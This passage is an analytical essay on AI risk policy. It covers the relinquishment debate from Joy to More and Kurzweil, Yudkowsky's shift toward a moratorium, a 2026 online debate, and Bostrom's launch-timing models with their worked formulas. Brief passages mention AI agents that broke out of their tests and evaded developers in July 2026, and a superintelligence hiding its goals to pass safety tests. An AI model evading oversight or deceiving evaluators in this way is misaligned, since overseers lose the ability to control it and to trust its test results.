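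Joy thought that checking compliance would be difficult but possible. A ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. Bans on nuclear weapons were fairly easy to verify because tests release radioactivity and military work was reasonably separate from commercial work. For the new technologies, inspectors would need a system like the one for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to reveal their trade secrets in return for new legal protection, citizens would lose some privacy, and scientists would swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

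Joy compared gains with losses and did not call for absolute precaution. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took care, and he asked whether more knowledge and more possessions were worth such a high risk of destruction. However, he never lists the research that should stop, which weakens his proposal. He wrote that people would first have to agree on what they wanted and where they were heading, which they have never done.

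### More's answer

Max More replied on 7 May 2000 in the Extropy Institute essay that likened Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

He argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered both cures and military power. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though everyone feared them and they were relatively easy to detect. Forcing people to comply, he said, would only turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

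More expected partial relinquishment to disarm only responsible people, so he concluded that open societies should speed up their research to understand the dangers first and prepare defences. That is sound advice about an engineered virus, since a country that understands the virus can work on a vaccine. It is much less convincing for a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, because a careful country's machine could be as deadly as a careless one's. More's argument holds here only if careful developers would succeed in controlling it.

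He did take the danger from AI seriously. He thought genetic engineering was a minor worry compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he accepted that transhumanists had to keep working on the problem of an unfriendly AI whose abilities grew explosively. He preferred that people absorb machine intelligence into their bodies and economies as it appeared, so that humans and machines would never become opposing sides. That would require human enhancement to keep up with AI, but so far AI has improved much faster than the technology for connecting it to a brain.

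More's moral objection was that the forbidden technologies might save lives. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time, through ageing and death. He called this the "serial extinction" of humanity, and predicted that later generations would be horrified that crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never marched for research into ageing.

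How well this comparison holds depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, it is fairly close, since everyone alive today will die if nobody cures ageing. Even then, a catastrophe next year would take seventy years from a child who would otherwise have grown old. On an impersonal view, the comparison fails, because ordinary deaths leave others to have children, which extinction would not.

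### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed with Joy more than his reputation as an optimist would suggest. Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the dangerous technologies were impossible. But he objected to giving up entire fields. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, could not be canceled like a single project, because engineers in every industry were making things smaller. He thought a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

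Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs and carry on with the rest. For example, a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, was that engineers should not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. Another idea was to forbid self-copying devices that carry their own instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so the operators could stop the copying by switching the server off.

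These are good rules because they prevent the worst accident and preserve most of the benefits. They also depend on engineers knowing which feature makes a device dangerous. Kurzweil's examples all concern nanotechnology, and he offers no equivalent for AI. One might be a rule against AI systems that train their own successors without supervision, but much of the useful AI research is now moving toward such systems.

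Kurzweil relied on defence against whatever the rules could not prevent. He pointed to computer viruses, which many people had expected to ruin computer networks. He estimated that antivirus programs had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the networks' value, and he thought people would try much harder against something lethal. No doubt they would, but the makers of antivirus software learned from thousands of attacks that did little lasting harm, and they could not have done so if the first serious virus had killed them.

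Kurzweil and More differ over compulsion. Kurzweil wanted regulators to oversee the work and police to use computer-assisted surveillance, though he knew this would strain privacy. More, by contrast, accepted narrow relinquishment only when it was voluntary and a safer technical route existed, and he expected the least careful developers to refuse even that. Kurzweil and Joy are therefore closer to each other on enforcement than either is to More, since both were willing to have laboratories monitored.

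### The proactionary principle, component by component

In 2004 More turned his objections into a general rule, the proactionary principle, which presumes that people should be free to innovate. He based *The Proactionary Principle* on discussions at an Extropy Institute meeting where Kurzweil was a keynote participant. The first version has seven components. A revised version from July 2005, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), lists ten, although it gives the number as nine.

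| Component | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof | Unchanged |
| Objectivity | Judge risks by the available science and allow for common biases | Adds explicit procedures, disinterested experts, devil's advocates and review panels |
| Comprehensiveness | Count lost opportunities and the risks of substitutes | Adds every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing |
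| Openness | Absent | Consider everyone affected and let them contribute |
| Simplicity | Absent | Use methods no more complex than necessary |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Unchanged |
| Symmetrical treatment | Judge technological and natural risks alike, and count benefits in full | Unchanged |
| Proportionality | Restrict only harms that are both significantly probable and severe, and only in proportion | Unchanged |
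| Prioritisation | Human and other intelligent life before other species; immediate, more certain and irreversible harms before distant, less certain and passing ones | Same order of priorities |
| Renew and refresh | Absent | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision later |

The revision is less one-sided than the original. In 2004 the opening summary placed duties only on people who wanted to restrict something, but in 2005 it also covered people deciding whether to develop a technology. The instruction to "protect" the freedom to innovate became one to give it "a high priority". Openness is also part of the 2005 version, so a company that built a superintelligence without consulting the people the superintelligence might kill could hardly claim to have followed it.

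More still placed the burden of proof on developers' opponents, however, whereas strict versions of the precautionary principle place it on developers. The evidence about superintelligence is too thin to prove anything, so whichever side carries the burden loses. This one component can therefore settle the matter before anyone considers the other nine.

### A harm that leaves nobody to learn from it

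More's principle relies on people discovering mistakes and correcting them. He wrote that being proactive includes "learning by acting", and he preferred to handle side effects by compensating victims and repairing damage. He also praised the common law, under which people pay for the harm they cause in proportion to how foreseeable it was. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive compensation, hear the case or learn from the mistake.

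More defended the principle with historical examples, arguing that strict precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. This is a fair warning about excessive caution, but humanity has survived every technology in the historical record, so the record would look the same whether or not some future technology could kill everyone.

Triage is the component least suited to extinction. Under it, cancer comes before superintelligence, because cancer is proven to kill and the threat from superintelligence is hypothetical. This is sensible for most dangers, since a hypothetical threat that turns out to be real will eventually produce victims and move up the list. Extinction would move up only after it had happened. A defender of More could answer that warning signs count as evidence, and that the AI agents that broke out of their tests in July 2026 have already made part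 of the threat known. But those agents showed that AI can evade its developers, and the further step to killing everyone would remain hypothetical until it happened.

Two other components support the opposite choice. Proportionality lets officials discount a harm that people could adapt to, but nobody can adapt to extinction, so the full harm counts. Prioritisation places irreversible harms above temporary ones and recommends the measure with the highest expected value. Suppose an agency could either prevent a disease that will certainly kill a million people or remove a 10 per cent chance that all 8 billion die. Triage favours preventing the disease, even though removing the risk of extinction would save 800 times as many lives in expectation. More does not explain which component should take precedence, and his sentence about expected value adds to the conflict by giving priority both to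 the more certain threat and to the irreversible one.

The obvious way to fix the principle is to exempt irreversible harm to all of humanity from triage. Anyone who thinks disaster significantly probable, as Christiano does, could then support restrictions on superintelligence under the principle, which would still protect the great majority of inventions. The principle would not allow a ban at any cost, because restrictions would have to be proportionate and their own downsides would still count.

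Renew and refresh, the last component More added, also fits a moratorium much better than it fits building superintelligence, because officials could reconsider a pause in ten years, with better evidence, but could not reconsider after allowing a fatal superintelligence. The same component rules out an irrevocable ban.

### Is existential risk foreign to transhumanism?

The sociologist Steve Fuller, who co-wrote *The Proactionary Imperative*, went further than More. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He complained that Bostrom treats risk as a threat when a transhumanist should treat it as an opportunity, and concentrates on preventing the worst instead of asking what radical change might make possible. Fuller also thought that Bostrom drew too sharp a line between people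 and machines. If being human is a matter of mind, and minds might one day exist in computers, humanity could survive the end of *Homo sapiens*.

Fuller's model of a proactionary thinker was Herman Kahn, an American Cold War nuclear strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. In a second IEET essay, from 2016, Fuller wrote that Kahn asked how to rebuild after losing between a quarter and a half of the world's people. Preparing for such a disaster produces useful inventions even if it never comes, and Fuller gave the internet as an example. Survivors might even have an advantage, just as countries that industrialised late could copy the successes of earlier ones and avoid their mistakes.

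All of this assumes survivors who can rebuild, and an existential catastrophe leaves none, so Kahn's planning and Bostrom's warnings are about different events. Fuller avoids this objection by denying that people could ever make something capable of killing everyone, but he gives no argument for that claim, and the whole dispute depends on it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, so it cannot show that people would have recovered from one.

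Fuller is right that attention to the worst case is somewhat precautionary, and that it has led some people to call for a halt to AI research, though he acknowledges that Bostrom does not want one. The charge that such attention is alien to transhumanism is weaker. *Transhumanism and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about extinction grew out of transhumanism, because plans for humanity's future are worthless if humanity goes extinct. More's reply to Joy supports this. In 2000, fourteen years before Bostrom's book on superintelligence, More insisted that transhumanists had already been discussing unfriendly AI.

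### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky began on the other side. At seventeen, he sent *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) to the transhumanists' Extropians mailing list, advertising a web page that gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Raised in Technophilia* that he had grown up believing the enemies of technology were nearly always wrong, and that he still thought this was mostly true. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines but causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones. His later fear of AI therefore did not come from a general preference for caution.

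His confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, when he heard other enthusiasts claim that defending against hostile nanotechnology would be easy. He thought attack had had the advantage over defence since the atomic bomb, and he noticed for the first time that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at stake. But he kept his plan and found a new reason for it, that AI had to come quickly, before nanotechnology did.

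Yudkowsky gave up the plan in late 2002, when he saw that his AI designs from 1997 would have been fatal if anyone had managed to build them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he had failed to grasp that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had compared himself with rival researchers, as though being the most careful team was enough to be safe, even though a problem can be too hard for every team. He had also argued that anyone who slowed down for safety would lose to someone who didn't. He came to think that people who say this find it easier to imagine losing a race than killing everyone by their own mistake.

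This is the best answer to More's claim that responsible people must hurry, since it identifies the assumption his claim depends on. It doesn't refute him, because a careful team's machine might still be less dangerous than a reckless team's, even if both are dangerous.

Yudkowsky's new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He compared building AI without that knowledge to stepping where there might be a landmine. The comparison works as long as standing still is safe, but More would say that people who are growing old cannot safely wait indefinitely.

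For years afterwards, Yudkowsky still put his hopes in research rather than legislation. He told the science journalist Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long in a world already full of computers. This was much the same as More's objection to Joy. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international halt.

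### Wanting the same future later

Yudkowsky still shares More's goal. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which he wrote with Nate Soares to accompany their book, says it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He and Soares hope for what they call wonderful transhumanist futures. They think rushing would forfeit those futures, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill the sick along with everybody else. They write that "now or never" is a false choice.

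Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families at risk for a possible cure. They offer the dying other hopes: ordinary medical research, narrow AI that speeds it up, and brain preservation, which would store people until medicine could revive them. The first two are reasonable, though they will come too late for many people who are ill now. Brain preservation is unlikely to work, since nobody has been revived from a preserved brain. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it because they think the odds of surviving superintelligence are even worse. Someone who put the danger from superintelligence at 10 per cent could accept everything else they say and still prefer to take the risk.

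In his 2023 exchange with More about AI risk, Wood had also complained that More gave readers a false choice between two options. He wanted people to study which regulations had worked or failed in other industries, to find a safer way to the same benefits.

Joy doubted that near-immortality was the right thing to want, and suspected that people who moved their minds into machines would lose their humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't share these doubts, so they argue for a conditional moratorium, however long, that would postpone superintelligence until people can do it properly. Even for them, the lost benefits count against a moratorium.

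### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More and Yudkowsky met online with Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and futurist who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, and Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer and designer who organised the event. All four had known each other for decades. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) promised an alternative to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

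Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives the fullest account. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built as a black box, by methods that leave its makers unable to understand how it thinks, would lead to disaster. He said the problem was not specific to today's chatbots. More replied that people are already dying of ageing, and that only a global authoritarian regime, itself an existential threat, could stop AI. He also asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against humanity.

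Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much as an AI with one goal would. Bill Gates wants many different things, he said, but will not give you a billion dollars. This answers the idea that complicated goals are safe in themselves. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that AIs with conflicting goals would restrain one another, as companies and states sometimes do, though people could still lose out in any bargain the AIs made.

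More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because good training data was running short and making the models larger was reaching its limits. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic later that year counts against this argument.

Sandberg stood between them. He favoured the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, which layers several imperfect safeguards so that each can catch what others miss. If four independent safeguards each missed one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all of them. But a clever adversary looks for weaknesses the safeguards share, so they would not be independent. Sandberg conceded that the layered safeguards would eventually fail. He thought nuclear weapons needed control from above, while companies and volunteers could handle computer viruses, and that AI might lie in between.

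Sandberg also offered a more hopeful reading of evolution. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it produced humans, who care about much else. AI might likewise develop richer values than it was trained to have. But humans also got out of natural selection's control, and by the same analogy AI would get out of human control. Yudkowsky did not want to bet on a blind process that had also produced so much horror.

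Vita-More wanted people and AI to adapt to each other, with people giving some weight to the preferences that AI systems express. Her Human+ AI Project accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as a certainty and of ignoring the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. The first charge applies to the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which allows no chance of survival. It matters less for policy, because a moratorium could be justified even if the probability of extinction were much lower than the title implies.

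They came closest to agreement on a different route to superhuman intelligence. Sandberg has long supported brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail that it works like the original. Yudkowsky was receptive, and imagined a hundred extremely cautious emulated people who would change one of their number slightly, watch what happened and proceed step by step. He said that many humans start out friendly and that you can tell whether making one smarter has worked, which you can't do with an AI that has merely learned to say the right things. Since 2000, More had been arguing that people should grow more intelligent along with their machines. Yudkowsky would accept enhancing humans as a way to reach superintelligence safely, but not as a reason to let AI companies carry on while enhancement catches up.

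The debaters' agreement did not extend to what to do about everyone else. Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China would be willing to bomb data centres in a country that defied it. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report from the openly pro-AI side, he would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Others at the debate preferred to build defences such as vaccines, which Mindplex describes as a "technological immune system". Kurzweil had made almost the same proposal in 2000, and Joy had already objected that such defences might be as dangerous as the weapons.

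Yudkowsky told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." He was right about most of what they discussed. If More believed that the first superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, he could not recommend it as a cure for ageing, and if Yudkowsky thought the danger negligible, he would presumably want it soon. But better forecasts might not resolve the disagreement entirely. Suppose both accepted that building superintelligence now carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that waiting forty years would cut the risk to 5 per cent. Many people alive today would die during the wait. More, who counts each of those deaths as part of an extinction already under way, could reasonably choose to build now, while someone who gave more weight to future generations could as reasonably wait.

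## What waiting costs the people alive today

How long a person alive today should want to wait for superintelligence depends on how fast the danger falls and how likely they are to die first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to calculate the answer. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, took the impersonal view, which makes even very long delays worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. The new paper takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and they lose far more from delay.

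Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it keeps adding up. The operation carries a large risk on a single day and offers many more years if it succeeds. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die waiting. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Hunt and Yampolskiy's, which likens building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed, but people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades. More called these deaths "serial extinction", and about 170,000 occur every day.

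### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Launching means putting it into wide use. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, and that after a successful launch medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

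(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent, which is still more than three times Ord's estimate of the danger.

These limits count against a permanent ban, at least for people who care only about their own life expectancy. They have little bearing on a moratorium, because never launching is the least attractive alternative to launching now. Waiting ten years could make the launch much safer, and most people alive today would still be alive when it happened.

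### When waiting stops paying

To find the best wait, let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone. Suppose safety research reduces that risk at a relative rate g, so a year's work removes about g × p.

A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years of life, which is 1,400. One more year of waiting therefore gains g × p/m1 years through the lower risk, plus the year that people live in the meantime. But a fraction m0 of them die during that year and miss a launch that would have given them (1 − p)/m1 years on average. Waiting stops paying when the gain equals the loss:

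g × p/m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(g + m0)

With Bostrom's figures, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1400. If g is 10 per cent, p* is about 19 per cent. At that risk, another year of research adds about 27 years to life expectancy, and living through the year adds one more. The 2.5 per cent of people who die that year lose about 1,130 years each, or about 28 years when averaged over everyone, which cancels the gain.

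If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes about nine and a half years to fall to 19 per cent. If it starts below 19 per cent, people should launch at once. As g approaches zero, p* approaches 1 − m1/m0, which is the same 97 per cent limit as before, because there is no reason to wait for research that doesn't reduce the risk.

Bostrom's Appendix A contains the same formula but measures progress slightly differently. He defines 10 per cent progress as removing exactly a tenth of the remaining risk by the end of each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of −ln(0.9), or 10.5 per cent. That makes p* 18.6 per cent and the wait 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, while waiting 20 years would raise it only to about 810.

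| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

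(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4 in the last column. A reader who recalculated it found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and progress in reducing it is slow. If progress is fast, a shorter wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting isn't worthwhile.

More and Yudkowsky might disagree about whether to build now at a 10 per cent risk or wait forty years for a 5 per cent risk, and the formula can also be used to compare these options. People alive today would have a life expectancy of 1,260 years if we build now, but about 515 if we wait, because nearly two-thirds of them would die during the wait. Even if waiting removed the risk entirely, it would increase their life expectancy only if the risk of building now were above about 61 per cent.

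But Bostrom's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 2.5 per cent a year, 22 per cent of people would die within ten years. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged. If the rate stayed at 0.8 per cent, p* would be below 7 per cent and the wait starting from a 50 per cent risk would be about 20 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so on his other assumptions the right wait is between nine and a half and 20 years.

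### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the starting risk is 50 per cent. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| What people value | 1% progress a year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
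| Life after a launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years of life matters most. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years at full value, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. For a pessimist like Yudkowsky, if the risk starts at 95 per cent and research removes a thousandth of it each year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 17 years to 784. Nobody alive today would survive that long without superintelligence, so for them a wait of 784 years amounts to a permanent ban.

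The better life would be after the launch, the less time people would wait, but only up to a point. If life became ten times as good, the wait in the middle column would fall to 4.1 years. However good life became, people would still wait if the starting risk was above 34 per cent and research removed a tenth of the risk each year, because they would want to be alive to enjoy that life.

The last row allows for caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubled or ended immediately. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a person's remaining life makes it worth about 1.67 times as much, so a person would want at least a 60 per cent chance of winning to accept that bet. This adjustment lengthens most waits only slightly.

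With 10 per cent progress, even these cautious people would launch once the risk had fallen to about 21 per cent, an expected loss of more than 1.6 billion lives. With 1 per cent progress, they would launch at 48 per cent. These are the points at which further waiting would do existing people more harm than good, and Bostrom does not present either figure as safe.

### Growth against extinction

Bostrom asks when to start running AI. The economist Charles Jones had already studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs, and a planner must decide when to stop it.

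The answer in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units. If every doubling of income adds another 0.7 units, a person should accept up to a 12 per cent risk of death for the first doubling and an 8 per cent risk for the fifth. If the first doubling adds 0.5 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, those limits are 9 per cent and 0.5 per cent. In the second case, the person should run the AI for a while and then stop, because once they are rich, more income adds too little to justify risking their life.

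Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. This helps explain why Bostrom's limits are so high. A person with plenty of money may have little use for more, but could still want another healthy decade. The case for hurrying would be much weaker if superintelligence made people richer but didn't extend their lives.

### The short pause at the end

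Bostrom thinks safety research will advance fastest just after someone has built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists, and the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for nearly four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years after that and 2 per cent from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

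In this scenario, the best pause before launching is nearly four months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent or more. Each pause ends at a point when research slows down, so its length depends on a timetable that Bostrom assumed. He gives plausible reasons for it but no data.

If the system were still five years away, Bostrom finds that it would often be best to build it sooner and then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the pause taking place. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent now and would fall by 5 per cent a year during the five years before the system arrives. Using his simplest measure, average years of life, the four possibilities are:

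| | With a 1.3-year pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system at once | 1,002 years | 700 years |
| Build it in five years | 960 years | 762 years |

Hurrying gains about 42 years if the pause happens and loses about 62 if it does not, so it is worthwhile only if the pause is at least 60 per cent likely. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, which is too short a lead for one company to pause alone for 1.3 years. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

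Safety tests let the launch date depend on evidence instead of being fixed in advance. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows whether the starting risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. A system with an 80 per cent risk fails four times in five, while systems with risks of 10 and 20 per cent both usually pass, so the tests are much better at identifying very dangerous systems than at telling moderately dangerous ones apart. In the scenario where the system already exists, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. With faster research in the middle years, testing instead brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk.

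All this assumes that people can study a dangerous system safely and that the system does not cheat on its tests. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests in July 2026 give reason to doubt the first assumption. A system that hid its goals would pass nearly every test, and people would launch it sooner because of the results.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live and how good their life is. With g at 10 per cent, the formula for p* implies that someone with five years left should accept any risk below about 66 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 14 per cent. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

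Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He points out that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The opposite conclusion follows if a life is complete at around seventy and later years add little. A launch would then endanger children, who have not had their seventy years, to give old people something of little value. Bostrom replies that people think this way because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living,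 though we can infer little from it about how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

Bostrom also identifies the worst-off by how people would fare without superintelligence, but a failed launch would create new victims. A child it killed at five would have had much less life than almost anyone who dies of old age, so a theory that gives priority to the people who end up worst off might favour waiting after all.

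### Future generations

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the position he finds in the paper abhorrent. He is most struck that Bostrom leaves out future generations after doing so much in earlier work to draw attention to them. Bostrom says openly that he is setting them aside for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed and then answer objections by saying he was only exploring one point of view. He adds that the later work may never appear if superintelligence arrives first.

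Bostrom defended himself in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse its conclusions all things considered. He sees it as one of several moral theories that share influence in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each one implies. He pointed out that his earlier papers had focused mostly on what follows from the impersonal view. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy.

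Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophical paper, but the choice of view largely determines the result. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching against the other threats to humanity that superintelligence might remove. Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who valued only their own survival should accept more. The formula for p* gives a similar result. Suppose that other threats carry a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year and that a successful launch would end them. If the formula counts extinction instead of individual deaths, m0 is 0.2 per cent and m1 is zero. With g at 10 per cent, p* falls from 19 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the wait when the risk starts at 50 per cent grows from nine and a half years to about 32.

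Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the purely selfish choice is to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, which would reduce their life expectancy to about 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

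How much people do care is uncertain. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. That suggests they would not sacrifice everything to prevent it, but giving up a tenth of a 1,120-year life is a much smaller sacrifice.

### Gambling with everyone's life

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that if a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone is acceptable, so is a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, yet it is better than the gamble in one way, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

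Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. His simplest model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it doesn't account for how the years are shared out. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from allowing a technology to progress, even if both had the same expected result. The first answer is fair, though risks of around 20 per cent are still acceptable under his later models, and the comparison with killing a fifth of humanity is nearly as disturbing. The second answer does little to defend a developer who knows the risk and chooses to launch, because that developer is doing more than allowing a technology to progress.

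The comparison with surgery has a related weakness. A patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life and can refuse, whereas a launch would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who had said no. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Even he thinks that requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too much, because it would amount to a complete ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. Responding to a similar complaint in his comments, Bostrom wrote that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should decide for humanity. A worldwide ban also raises a problem of consent, because it would bind dying people who had never agreed to it.

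### What else people want

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that besides a long and pleasant life, people want their children to flourish, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents might delay a launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people might hurry one for their parents'. He also thought AI could help people understand the world better. He accepted that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

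Häggström gives his age as 58, so he probably has about 25 years left, and the formula implies that he should accept a risk of about 28 per cent. He finds this appalling. He suspects that most people would think it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Someone could reply that these people have not thought about it carefully, but Häggström calls it paternalism to risk everybody's life on the theory that they would agree if they had.

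### The assumed gain in lifespan

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing. Bostrom said he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but it matters less than it seems to. If a safe superintelligence had only an even chance of providing such long lives, and otherwise left life expectancy unchanged, p* would still be about 19 per cent at 10 per cent progress. The gain has to be much smaller before waiting is clearly better. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, p* would be under 7 per cent, and the wait starting from a 50 per cent risk would be about 20 years.

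The figure is also an average. If a few thousand billionaires lived for 1,400 years and everyone else's lives stayed the same, the average would hardly change and the launch would not be worth a noticeable risk. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit out of the paper.

Another reader objected that extinction may not be the worst result, because a superintelligence, or the people controlling it, could keep others alive in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's models, the only harm from a failed launch is the loss of future years. If a failure were as bad as a success was good, the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. But Bostrom also notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction could be lower than the chance of building such an AI.

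### Treating ageing another way

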